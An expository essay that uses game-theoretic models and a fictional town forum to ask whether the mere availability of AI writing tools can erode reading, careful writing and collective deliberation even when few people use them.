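# Can the Availability of AI Writing Harm Collective Deliberation Even When Few People Use It?

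## What does it mean for AI writing to do harm without being used?

Collective deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who want to form a judgement or reach a decision together. It happens in parliaments and juries, and also in comment threads, committee emails and public consultations, where people mostly write. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone in a written discussion has been able to get a fluent argument for almost any position in seconds. Most worries about this concern the machine-written arguments themselves, but another is that people treat each other's writing differently merely because a machine could have written it.

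In an imaginary town, the council wants to close the high street to cars, and residents are discussing the plan on a forum. One resident spends two mornings counting delivery vans and posts eight paragraphs about what she found. She reports that most deliveries arrive before nine, so closing the street from ten would suit both the shops and the people who want a quiet street. A few years earlier, her neighbours would have read to the end, and somebody would have asked which mornings she counted. Now they read the first lines, notice that the post is long, orderly and polite, think a chatbot could have written it, and scroll on. The replies deal only with her opening sentence. She notices this and keeps her next post to two lines, and other careful writers also decide that long posts aren't worth writing. Although a person wrote every post on the forum, the residents end up choosing between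 a full closure and none because nobody read the paragraph that proposed a compromise.

### Availability, contamination and substitution

The claim concerns two versions of that forum. Both have the same residents, street and plan, and nobody uses AI in either. In the first version, AI writing tools do not exist. In the second, they exist and everybody knows it. The availability effect is the difference between the two discussions, and the claim is that people in the second read less closely, write less carefully and reach a poorer judgement. The effect could also be beneficial, since readers who grew wary of smooth prose might start checking figures. Real forums contain some AI text, so in practice the question is whether the harm can be large while use is small.

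Contamination is the change caused by the actual presence of AI-written texts, including the crowding out of other texts. For example, the Planning Advisory Service, which supports English planning offices, reports in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that councils receive growing numbers of AI-generated comments on planning applications, some of them overly long and with invented policies or case law. An officer who searches for a nonexistent court case has less time to consider a real objection.

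Substitution happens when people leave a discussion because they ask a chatbot instead. A resident who wonders how the closure would affect the buses gets an answer in private and never posts the question. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) points out that no community scrutinises such an answer or keeps it in a public archive.

The usual example is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) cites falls in participation there and at Wikipedia after generative AI arrived, with no comparable fall on the discussion site Reddit. Researchers dispute how much of this chatbots caused. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists earlier estimates, including a 25% drop in Stack Overflow activity relative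 to other websites. That comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that affected Stack Overflow alone. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice with 90 hobby communities, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out any decline in posts larger than 3.4%. When they repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found "effects" as large as the published ones, because the communities were already diverging. These findings all concern people looking for information. Residents arguing about what their town should do want more from each other than facts, so a chatbot replaces only part of what they come for.

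The three can be hard to tell apart from outside. A forum may go quiet because its members have turned to chatbots, or because its careful writers have left after finding that readers paid little attention. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a California case in which some 20,000 emails reached the South Coast Air Quality Management District before its board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against a rule phasing out gas appliances. The agency later contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. The agency never established that AI wrote the emails, and people faked public comments long before chatbots. Still, it is considering a human-verification check for all submissions, which would burden people who write their own. Part of that burden comes from actual deception and part from everyone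 now knowing that such deception is possible, but the case gives no way to separate the two.

### What deliberation asks of writers and readers

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as an exchange in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests regarding matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that bad deliberation still counts as deliberation. They also list ideals for good deliberation, which theorists keep revising. Early theorists asked participants to give reasons, and later ones broadened this to relevant considerations, including personal testimony and stories. Mutual respect has remained an ideal throughout. It includes listening actively and trying to understand what a statement means to the person making it.

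Somebody has to do the work at both ends. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, built an economic model in which the writer's effort and the reader's attention are both costly, and each bears only their own cost. Call the effort *x* and the attention *y*, each between 0 and 1. The chance that the reader takes in what the writer knows is

*p* = *xy*.

With an effort of 0.8 and attention of 0.5, the chance is 0.4. If attention falls to 0.1, the chance falls to 0.08. The writer also gains less from trying harder, since another 0.1 of effort now adds 0.01 to the chance instead of 0.05. Likewise, a reader gains less from paying attention when the writing is careless. In the basic model, the reader chooses how much attention to give before seeing how much effort the writer has made, so the choice depends on the effort the reader expects. Someone deciding whether to open a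 long post is in nearly that position, although the first few lines give some sign of the writer's effort.

The right to speak also depends on attention for its value. Scudder (2019), in *Why it's bad for democracy when we ignore the voices*, calls the fair consideration of what others say "uptake", and argues that citizens who may speak but are ignored by everyone have no real say in the decision. Uptake does not require agreement, but readers cannot know that a view deserves rejection until they have considered it. The skimming residents reject posts based on their length and polish, before considering what they say. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, count limited attention among the main obstacles to online deliberation even without AI, so the residents' skimming should be compared with the patchy reading people did before.

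Readers also need grounds for believing that a writer means and understands what a post says. A reader who checks an argument in full can judge it without knowing who or what wrote it, but few readers can do this for every argument. Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader who has one minute, or little mathematics, gets almost nothing from the text and has to judge the author instead. Most forum posts get about a minute. Even with more time, readers can't confirm from the text alone that the writer really counted the vans, or that she would accept a closure from ten o'clock. Bächtiger and colleagues report that theorists have come to tolerate some insincerity in greetings and compliments, but not on matters of substance.

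None of this makes labour valuable for its own sake. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarise long debates, translate, and help people say things they struggle to put into words. They also hold that the benefits of deliberation, such as changed preferences and mutual justification, require human engagement. A resident who uses a chatbot to tidy up her own argument has still done the thinking, but her readers see only the tidied text.

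### Equilibrium and costly signals

Each side's effort depends on what it expects from the other, so the argument belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no one can gain by changing only their own, and a game can have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, the opening example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare 1, and nothing 0, then both hunting stag is an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone catches nothing, but it leaves both worse off than hunting stag together. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

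Dewatripont and Tirole's model also always has an equilibrium in which the sender makes no effort and the receiver gives no attention, because neither gains anything by trying alone. In a written discussion, this is the silent equilibrium, in which no one writes because no one reads, and no one reads because no one expects anything worth reading. If starting to write or read takes a fixed amount of effort, a small fall in what either side stands to gain can end communication abruptly rather than gradually reduce it.

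The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes how expectation alone can defeat an army. Each soldier realizes that the others have reason to run, so he runs too, and the army flees "before the enemy has fired a shot". The enemy must exist, but it need not do anything. Similarly, a chatbot that nobody uses could harm a forum if members expect others to use it and act on that expectation. Experiments would have to test whether forum members reason like the soldiers.

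Some games have no equilibrium in which every player makes a fixed choice. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A predictable player loses, so in equilibrium both choose at random with even odds. In a mixed equilibrium like this one, some people choose at random, with odds that leave the other side indifferent between its options. On a forum, readers might heed some posts (read them and let them influence their judgement) and skip others. People with nothing to say might sometimes bluff by posting something made to look considered.

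The effort that bluffing takes normally limits it. A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacks the quality it indicates. Suppose that a considered post takes an evening's work, which any resident counts as a loss of 3, and that readers heed such posts. Influence over the street is worth 10 to a resident who cares about it and 1 to a resident who does not. Posting leaves the first 7 better off and the second 2 worse off, so only the resident who cares will post, and readers can infer from a post that its writer cares. If a chatbot reduces the loss to 0.1, posting benefits both residents, and readers can no longer tell from a post whether its writer cares.

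The California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to personal messages, where generative AI may lead readers to think a message took less effort and to find it less credible.

### Mental proof

In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) combine costly signalling with an idea from computer science. They define a mental proof as an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind. People rely on such proofs where trust is low and honesty is hard to enforce, as in hiring and dating. The same conditions hold in a forum of near-strangers with opposed interests.

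Signalling shows others what a person values. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the example of an apology. A person who cares about a friendship will spend an evening finding the right words, and a person who doesn't care would rather spend it on something else, so the injured friend learns from the effort as well as the words. In the same way, the resident's eight paragraphs about delivery vans are evidence that the street matters to her.

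In computer science, a proof of knowledge is a procedure in which one party convinces another that it has some piece of information, such as a secret key, by doing something that would be very hard without it. A written argument can work in a similar way. If the resident explains why the closure should start at ten rather than nine, and addresses the bakery's noon delivery, her neighbours can conclude that she understands how the street works. Effort matters less here. A shopkeeper might write the same argument in five minutes and be just as convincing, because someone who didn't know the street would have got it wrong.

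Easy imitation weakens writing as proof of both concern and knowledge. With AI, people who do not care about an issue can produce a careful-looking post with little effort, and those who do not understand it can present competent reasoning. The damage may be uneven. A chatbot can write the general case for pedestrian streets as well as most residents can, but it has not counted the vans on this particular street. If it invented a count, a neighbour who knows the street might notice. Local detail may therefore keep some value as proof of knowledge after polish and length have lost their value as signals of concern.

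AI writing can harm honest writers who never use it, because readers may still doubt their sincerity. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe the reader's doubt as "They may have used an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and a writer cannot remove that doubt simply by not using one. They come closest to describing an availability effect when they remark that people discount sincere beliefs once it is generally known that anyone can simulate them without effort. They also allow that it sometimes helps to lose a signalling equilibrium, in which effort serves as proof of sincerity. Such proof is demanding and favours people with spare time. Enríquez and colleagues make a similar complaint about town halls, which reward time, confidence and rhetorical skill.

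Wojtowicz and DeDeo's general argument about the loss of proof does not show that harm occurs when use is rare, and the evening's-work example gives a reason for doubt. Readers in that example stop learning from careful posts because everyone can now benefit from posting ones that take little effort. But then we should expect many people to post them, which would cause contamination as well as a loss of trust. If hardly anyone posts them, a reader who knows this should still take a careful post at face value. Rare use and lost attention can occur together only if readers overestimate how much AI text there is, or if something keeps its use low while still leaving readers good reason not to read.

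## How can an option nobody takes stop people reading and writing?

AI writing may stay rare because readers stop reading. A post that nobody will open isn't worth the few seconds it takes to generate. If readers give up because they expect AI text, people who would have used a chatbot have no reason to post. Neither do people who would have written with care, which takes more effort. A small game with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake.

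### A game with one writer and one reader

A writer can post her own text, post AI text, or post nothing. Writing her own text takes time and effort worth 5 to her, and she gains 10 if someone reads it. Posting AI text takes time and effort worth 0.5, and she gains 6 if someone reads it, because it makes her general point but leaves out what she learned by counting delivery vans. At the same moment, a reader decides whether to set aside time for the forum, which uses time worth 1 to him whatever he finds there. He gains 3 from reading her own text and nothing from reading AI text, since he could have asked a chatbot himself. In each cell below, the writer's payoff comes first and the reader's second.

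| | He reads | He does not read |
|---|---|---|
| She writes her own text | 5, 2 | −5, 0 |
| She posts AI text | 5.5, −1 | −0.5, 0 |
| She posts nothing | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without AI, the middle row is missing. She does best to write if he reads, and he does best to read if she writes. Her writing and his reading are therefore an equilibrium, in which she gets 5 and he gets 2.

The middle row adds the option of posting AI text. If he reads, AI text gives her 5.5 instead of the 5 she would get from her own. If he doesn't, she loses 0.5 instead of 5. AI text is better for her whatever he does, so she never posts her own. He can work this out, and expects to find only AI text or nothing on the forum. Reading would lose him 1 and gain him nothing, so he doesn't read. She can work that out too, and posts nothing. Both end up with 0. The discussion is gone, even though the forum contains no AI text.

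This is a commitment problem because the writer would be better off if she could bind herself in advance, for instance by drafting her post in front of a witness. A promise to write her own text does not help, because if the reader believed it, she would gain 0.5 by breaking it, and he would find out only after spending his time. The possibility of that gain leaves her 5 worse off and him 2 worse off, even though she never gets it.

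The reader and the writer need not choose at the same moment. If he first sees that there is a post, but not how she produced it, he still has every reason to think it is AI text. The result depends on his being unable to tell before reading. If he could recognise her own text at a glance, he would read it and skip AI text, and she would go back to writing. Similarly, in Dewatripont and Tirole's model of communication, a sender works harder if the receiver sees her effort before deciding how closely to listen.

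### When availability does no harm

The result depends on the price of the temptation. Suppose AI text costs the writer *c* instead of 0.5. When he reads, her own text gives her 10 − 5 = 5 and AI text gives her 6 − *c*, so she prefers AI text only if *c* is below 1. In general, the good equilibrium fails when the cost that AI saves her exceeds the benefit that she forfeits by using it:

*cost of own text* − *cost of AI text* > *benefit of own text* − *benefit of AI text*.

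In the example, she saves 4.5 by using AI and gives up 4. If AI text took her 2 units of effort, perhaps because she had to check and correct it, she would save only 3 and still give up 4. She would then write her own text as long as he read it, and he would have good reason to read it. A pair who were writing and reading before AI could then carry on as before, so availability alone would do no harm.

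Even if nobody uses AI text, having the option can mean that people need more confidence in each other before they read and write. Without AI, the writer prefers writing to silence if she thinks the chance that the reader will read is above 50%. With AI text available at a cost of 2, she prefers writing her own text only if she thinks that chance is above 75%, because AI text wastes less of her time if he doesn't read. If AI text costs 3 or more, it is never her best choice, so its availability makes no difference.

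Writing her own text takes an effort of 5, so AI can save her at most 5, however easy it becomes to use. A writer who would lose more than that by using AI keeps writing. Generating text has taken almost no effort since the first chatbots, so further progress matters mainly because it brings AI text closer to doing for her what her own text would do, which reduces what she loses by using it.

Better AI text would also change the reader's choice. If it became worth 1.5 to him, more than the 1 he gives up by reading, he would read it and the writer would post it. The forum would fill with AI text, leaving him with 0.5 instead of the 2 he had before AI. This would be contamination rather than silence. The game ends in silence only if AI text is good enough to tempt the writer but too poor to be worth reading.

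The example also leaves out other reasons people write, such as enjoying it or wanting their view on record. If the writer got satisfaction worth more than 0.5 from writing her own post, and the reader knew this, the good equilibrium would return. Because such a small change can overturn the result, the example warns that the harm could happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

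The silent equilibrium already exists in the game without AI. When AI text costs less than 1, its availability removes the other equilibrium. When it costs more, both equilibria exist, and the arrival of AI can do damage only by changing which one people expect.

A writer's effort and a reader's attention rise and fall together, so a small doubt about either can grow. Dewatripont and Tirole show this in a version of their model where the two sides communicate twice. If the receiver fails to understand the first time, he infers that the sender has little at stake. He then listens less closely the second time, and may stop listening altogether. Chatbots give a reader one more reason to conclude from a dull first post that the writer has little at stake, even if the writer was only tired.

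This spiral requires that each side's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. Dewatripont and Tirole also consider efforts that can replace each other, so that success depends on their sum. In that case, as long as the two sides communicate at all, one does more when the other does less. For example, a patient neighbour can work out the point of a muddled post by someone who knows the street. But no amount of patience will get a count of vans from a text whose author never counted them. A reader who suspects AI worries more about empty text than muddled text, so the spiral describes his problem better.

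The classic account of self-fulfilling beliefs comes from the economics of discrimination. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled workers who decide whether to make an investment, such as studying hard, that qualifies them for a better job. The effort this takes varies from worker to worker. Employers cannot see who has invested, only each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test. If they believe that few members of a group have invested, they demand a higher score from that group. Its members then gain less from investing, so fewer of them do, which confirms the employers' belief. Two groups that start out identical can therefore end up in different equilibria.

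In the extreme case, employers believe that nobody in a group is qualified. They then give none of its members the better job, so nobody in the group invests in becoming qualified. Under the model's standard assumptions, this equilibrium is also stable: if employers became slightly more optimistic, they would return to their original belief with experience. Workers and employers would both do better in an equilibrium where more people invest. But a single employer cannot bring that about by lowering its standard for the better job, because workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet.

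A forum can get stuck in the same way. One attentive neighbour is not enough reason to spend an evening writing if the writer cannot count on reaching her. The forum's problem is worse, though, because Coate and Loury require employers' beliefs to match what workers actually do, while a reader who has stopped reading could be wrong about why there is nothing to read. He may think that AI text would cost a particular writer 0.5 when it would really cost her 2, and her posts will not correct him because she never writes any. Coate and Loury also note that employers might blame a group's poor results on inherent limitations when the employers' own expectations produced them. Forum members could similarly blame chatbots for thin posts that their own skimming encouraged.

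### Other options that make people worse off

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every journey longer. In the usual textbook example, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens an instant shortcut that joins the two narrow stretches. Everyone takes it, and the journey now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to either old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody switches. The journey would still take 65 minutes if nobody used the shortcut.

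*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) applies the idea to people who can take their questions to a chatbot or a forum. The forum is more useful when more people use it, while the chatbot's answers go out of date until its owner retrains it. At first the chatbot is better, so people leave the forum. The forum then gets worse, so the owner can retrain the chatbot less often and still keep its users. Over time, people can end up worse off than if they had only ever had the forum. In one example, nearly everyone drifts to the forum if 70% or fewer start with the chatbot, and nearly everyone stays with the chatbot if 80% or more start there. In either version, the harm comes from people switching to AI, so it can't happen if nobody uses it.

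Another paper by Taitler and Ben-Porat, *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025), comes closer to the commitment game. It models teamwork, comparing a team whose members are barred from using AI with one whose members must use it. It measures the damage by the "price of generativity", the team's output without AI divided by its output with AI. In the running example, two people's contributions multiply, as writing and reading do. Without AI, one person makes full effort, the other makes an effort of 0.25, and the output is 4. With AI, the second person can contribute nearly as much for no effort and stops trying. The output falls to about 3.6, so the price of generativity is about 1.12. The person who stopped trying is better off and the partner is worse off.

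Their more surprising result is that a tool that adds almost nothing to a person's contribution can reduce that person's effort from full to none. A weak chatbot could therefore badly damage a shared task. But the result compares banning AI with using it, so it does not show what happens when AI is available and people don't use it.

Two other recent models also depend on people actually using AI. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, cheap AI content makes good content harder to find, and past a certain point more of it lowers welfare. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) examines how AI models decline when they learn from AI output. In its simplest case, everyone ends up using AI for at least one of two tasks.

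An option can also do harm because others prepare for its use. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a defender who can guess which of two situations she is in or decline to guess. A wrong guess leaves her with −10, so without help she declines. Her attacker knows this and picks a move that leaves her with 3. If a well-meaning AI will privately tell her the truth, the attacker foresees that she will guess correctly and picks a different move, which leaves her with 2. She would be better off if the AI could commit to saying nothing, just as the writer would be better off if she could give up her chatbot. Unlike the writer, the defender receives the advice and acts on it.

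The threat of competition is the best-known example of an option that has an effect without being used. A bakery may cut its prices because a supermarket has permission to build next door, and the supermarket may then decide not to build because of the low prices. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, find a similar effect with AI. In their model, publishers sell content that combines facts of interest to everyone with material for particular tastes, and a free AI offers an alternative. The AI's reliability is the probability that it gets the truth right. Suppose there are four publishers, and readers care as much about the common facts as about their own tastes. Liu and Zhu's formulas then imply that the AI has no effect if its reliability is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and about 0.61, publishers lower their prices for their most devoted readers,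 who had been paying the most. Nobody switches to the AI, and the content stays the same. Above 0.61, some readers leave, and publishers concentrate on the tastes of those who remain.

So in the middle range, the AI's availability alone has an effect, and readers benefit from it. That changes when Liu and Zhu let the AI learn from what publishers produce. Publishers then cut back on the facts that everyone values, partly to make the AI a weaker rival, and they can do so before any reader has switched to it. This result depends on publishers making their living from selling content. Residents arguing about a street don't charge their neighbours to read what they write, though some might hold back work that they expect a chatbot to learn from.

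Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies a case in between, where some people use AI but the damage comes from others who could use it and don't. For example, strong job applicants might show their ability by writing more than a weak applicant would find worthwhile. If an employer's good opinion is worth 6 units of effort, and a page takes a weak applicant 3 units and a strong one 1, then two pages are enough, and the strong applicant spends 2 units. If AI cuts the effort per page to 1 and 0.5, the strong applicant has to write six pages to put off a weak one, which takes 3 units. Weak applicants write nothing extra in either case, and the employer learns exactly as much as before. Strong applicants use AI for every page and are still worse off, because they have to guard against imitation that never happens. Similarly, a serious resident on a forum might have to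 show readers ever more proof of having done the work, though those readers have little time to look at it.

The commitment game is consistent with these models, but only the commitment game includes an AI tool that destroys an exchange even though nobody uses it.

### Why forums have not gone silent

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, people still write to each other on forums and get answers, so a theory that predicted silence everywhere would be wrong. But the game has only one writer and one reader, while real forums have many writers and readers who want different things.

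Suppose that 60 of 100 writers care so much about the details that AI text would be worth only 2 to them, while the other 40 are like the writer above. Suppose also that the effort of reading varies evenly across readers, from 0 to 3, and that a post is worth more to its writer when a larger share of readers read it. Before AI, everyone writes their own text and everyone reads. Once AI text is available at a cost of 0.5, the 40 switch to it. If readers cannot tell the posts apart, a post is now worth 1.8 to them on average, so the 60% whose effort is below 1.8 keep reading. With that many readers, the 60 careful writers are left with 1 if they write their own text and 0.7 if they use AI, so they keep writing and a smaller discussion survives.

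The forum can still go silent if only 50 of the 100 writers are careful. A post is then worth 1.5 on average, and half the readers remain. Now the careful writers also do better with AI text, which leaves them with 0.5, than with their own text, which leaves them with 0. They stop writing, and the remaining readers stop reading. In their teamwork model, Taitler and Ben-Porat likewise find that a member who adds almost nothing may be keeping up everyone else's effort, so removing that member can set off a cascade.

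The surviving forum is a problem for the argument because 40% of its posts are AI text. At a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 6, AI text is worth posting if more than one reader in twelve will look at it. So in a mixed crowd where all posts look alike, a partial loss of attention comes with plenty of AI use, and most of the harm is then contamination by AI text.

If readers can sort posts by something they see before reading, a forum could lose one kind of post and keep others, even if nobody uses AI. Each kind of post is then a separate game between readers and writers. Long arguments from strangers might disappear because AI text could largely substitute for them, while people go on reading posts by neighbours they know and looking at photographs of the junction. Nobody would use AI to generate long arguments either, since nobody would open them. The forum would still look active and contain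 no AI text, but it would have lost long arguments from strangers. The two groups of workers in Coate and Loury's model end up in different equilibria in the same way, although writers, unlike those workers, can switch groups by changing their style.

Readers also differ in how carefully they read. Dewatripont and Tirole cite persuasion experiments in which people examined arguments more carefully when the subject affected them personally, and less carefully when they shared responsibility for judging with others. These experiments studied how people take in arguments, so they apply to deliberation better than most evidence from labour markets does. They suggest that a shopkeeper on the high street will keep reading long posts about the closure after other residents have stopped. The other residents may also read less because they assume somebody else is checking.

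*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models academic publishing, where readers have limited time to check papers and use authors' reputations to decide whose work to check. As AI reduces the effort of writing, the range of authors whose work they check narrows gradually from both ends. Outsiders go unread, while readers take well-known authors on trust. The range shrinks to a single level of reputation only when writing takes no effort at all. If AI also reduces the effort of checking, and does so twice as fast as it reduces the effort of writing, the range widens instead, and readers check every paper by the time the effort of writing has halved.

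The writers in that model do use AI, and a forum has no referees. But a forum's regular members have reputations, and their neighbours have little time. If those neighbours also sorted posts by reputation, they would ignore a newcomer's good argument, and nobody would ask a respected regular which mornings she had counted.

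## When does AI writing stay rare while readers' attention falls?

A bluff is worth posting only if someone is likely to take it seriously. When a chatbot makes bluffing easier, readers may therefore become warier until bluffing is no more worthwhile than before, and bluffs may not become more common. People in such a discussion still write and read, unlike the pair in the commitment game, but readers ignore more of what sincere writers tell them.

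### Letters of recommendation

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which a professor recommends a student to an employer. The student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. A weak letter takes no effort, but the effort of writing a strong one reduces the professor's payoff by 4. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 2 by hiring a typical one, and gets 0 by hiring nobody.

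Complete honesty cannot last. If only strong students got strong letters, the employer would hire everyone who had one, and the professor could gain 6 − 4 = 2 by writing one for a typical student. If every student got one, the employer would lose 0.5 on average by hiring and would ignore the letters. In the mixed equilibrium between these extremes, the professor writes a strong letter for every strong student and for a typical student with probability *q*, and an employer who sees a strong letter hires the student with probability *p*.

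The employer is indifferent when strong students hold two thirds of the strong letters, since 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. Strong and typical students are equally common, so half of the typical students must get an undeserved letter, which means *q* = 1/2. The professor is indifferent about writing such a letter when 6*p* = 4, so *p* = 2/3.

Suppose that AI reduces the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. *q* depends only on the employer's payoffs, which have not changed, so half of the typical students still get undeserved strong letters. But *p* must now satisfy 6*p* = 1, so the employer heeds only one strong letter in six, and a strong student's chance of being hired falls from 2/3 to 1/6. The professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. Immorlica and colleagues attribute this loss to the professor's inability to commit to writing without AI. The game also has an equilibrium in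 which the employer ignores all letters and the professor writes only weak ones, much like the silent equilibrium on a forum.

AI use is not rare in this example, because the professor uses it for every strong letter, including the deserved ones. The employer also makes one decision about one person and cannot ask the professor questions, while forum members can ask each other. The example applies to forums only in that each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs.

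### A forum with few bluffs

In a modified version of the street-closure example, only bluffers use AI. The numbers are illustrative. Half of the forum's potential writers are informed. Writing a post takes an informed writer 4 units of effort, mostly to find things out, which a chatbot cannot do for her, and she gains the equivalent of 10 units if a reader heeds it. The other half have nothing to report but would like some influence. Bluffing takes them *k* units of effort, and they gain the equivalent of 6 units if a reader heeds the bluff. Before AI, *k* was 4.

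A reader cannot tell the two kinds of post apart. If he heeds a sincere post, he gains 1 because he understands the plan better. If he heeds a bluff, he loses 19, perhaps because he repeats an invented figure at a public meeting. Skipping a post leaves him with 0. When bluffs make up a share *b* of the posts, he is indifferent between heeding and skipping if

(1 − *b*) × 1 − *b* × 19 = 0, so *b* = 1/(1 + 19) = 5%.

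With 100 potential writers, all 50 informed ones post, and on average two or three of the other 50 bluff. A bluffer is indifferent between posting and staying quiet when the chance of being heeded is *k*/6.

| Cost of a bluff (*k*) | Bluffs among posts | Chance that a reader heeds a post | Informed writer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 67% | 2.67 |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 1 |
| 2.4 | 5% | 40% | 0 |
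| Below 2.4 | No posts | – | 0 |

When *k* falls, readers heed fewer posts even though bluffs end up no more common, because more writers would bluff if readers did not react. Suppose *k* fell from 4 to 3 and readers still heeded two posts in three. Each bluff would bring its writer 4 on average, which is more than *k*, so all 50 uninformed writers would bluff. Half the posts would then be bluffs, and readers would lose 9 on average from each post they heeded. They would therefore heed fewer posts, until bluffing stopped being profitable.

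When *k* reaches 2.4, an informed writer has only a 40% chance of being heeded, which is just enough to justify her effort of 4. When *k* is lower, no level of attention keeps the discussion going. If readers heed enough posts to keep informed writers, every uninformed writer bluffs too, and at least half of the posts are bluffs. If readers heed fewer, the informed writers leave and only bluffs can remain. In both cases readers stop heeding posts, so even a bluff that takes little effort is no longer worth posting, and nobody posts.

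Silence is also an equilibrium when *k* is above 2.4, but it is more fragile there. To post on a silent forum, an informed writer needs a 40% chance that a reader will heed her, and a bluffer needs a higher chance. A reader who sees a post therefore has reason to think it is sincere. When *k* is below 2.4, the bluffer needs a lower chance than the informed writer, so the reader has reason to ignore the post.

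A moderator would learn little about the harm by counting AI-written posts. They made up 5% of posts both when *k* was 3.9 and readers heeded 65% of posts, and when *k* was 2.5 and readers heeded 42%. She would find no AI-written posts on the silent forum.

Above 2.4, some people use AI, so the harm is not purely an availability effect. Little of the harm is contamination, though, because AI-written bluffs replace an equal number of handwritten ones. Readers pay less attention because more bluffs would appear if they paid more. A few actual bluffs have to remain, since readers who knew there were none would heed everything. Below 2.4, nobody uses AI, and the whole loss is an availability effect.

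Biologists know this pattern from models of begging. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) analyses a game in which a child, who may be needy or healthy, can beg at some loss to its own fitness, and its parent decides whether to give up a resource such as food. When this loss is too small to deter healthy children, the game can have a "hybrid equilibrium", in which needy children always beg, healthy children sometimes do, and the parent responds to begging only some of the time, at a rate proportional to the loss.

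Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game. Populations were much more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium than the fully honest one that costly signals can support. But they rarely reached the hybrid equilibrium when begging cost almost nothing, because it then lies very close to the equilibrium in which the parent never responds. Populations can also cycle near the hybrid equilibrium, so bluffing on a forum might rise and fall around 5% rather than settle there. *Communication without common interest* (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that people, too, can communicate partially when a signal costs too little to align their interests.

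### Conditions for rare use

In general, the share of bluffs that leaves readers indifferent is

*gain from a sincere post* / (*gain from a sincere post* + *loss from a bluff*).

Bluffs therefore stay rare only if readers lose much more by heeding a bluff than they gain by heeding a sincere post. In the letter example, the employer's loss is only twice the gain, and a third of the strong letters are undeserved. A casual forum reader who loses no more from a bluff than he gains from a sincere post will keep heeding posts even when half of them are bluffs. If the loss rose from 19 to 99 times the gain, bluffs would fall from 5% to 1% of posts, and readers would heed as many posts as before. The 5% in the example is more plausible for a councillor who may cite a post in a public decision than for someone reading to pass the time.

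There must also be enough people who would bluff if they stood to gain. Kane and Zollman include a similar condition, that a parent who knew nothing about the child's state would prefer to keep the food. On the forum, if only 3 of the 100 potential writers were uninformed, all of them could bluff and readers would still heed every post. AI can create this condition by enabling people to produce plausible posts they could never have written themselves. Suppose a bluff used to cost more than 6, so nobody bluffed and readers heeded every post. If AI cuts the cost to 3, bluffs rise from none to 5% of posts, and attention falls by half.

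The result also depends on readers being unable to tell the texts apart. *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* finds that AI may hinder communication when the message signals quality, because good messages become harder to distinguish. It finds mostly better outcomes when the difficulty is getting a message noticed and absorbed.

Even imperfect recognition of bluffs makes a large difference in the forum example. Suppose readers recognize half of all bluffs before heeding them and never mistake a sincere post for a bluff. At *k* = 2, they can then heed two thirds of the posts that look sincere, as many as they did before AI, and informed writers stay. Bluffs would nearly double to almost 10% of all posts. More AI text can thus coincide with more attention, and making posts easier to check might have a similar effect.

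Finally, AI has to help bluffers more than sincere writers. If AI halved the effort of posting for both groups on the forum, informed writers would still find it worthwhile, and they would keep posting however far both groups' effort fell together. As it fell, readers would heed fewer posts, as in the letter example, but nearly every post would be AI-assisted.

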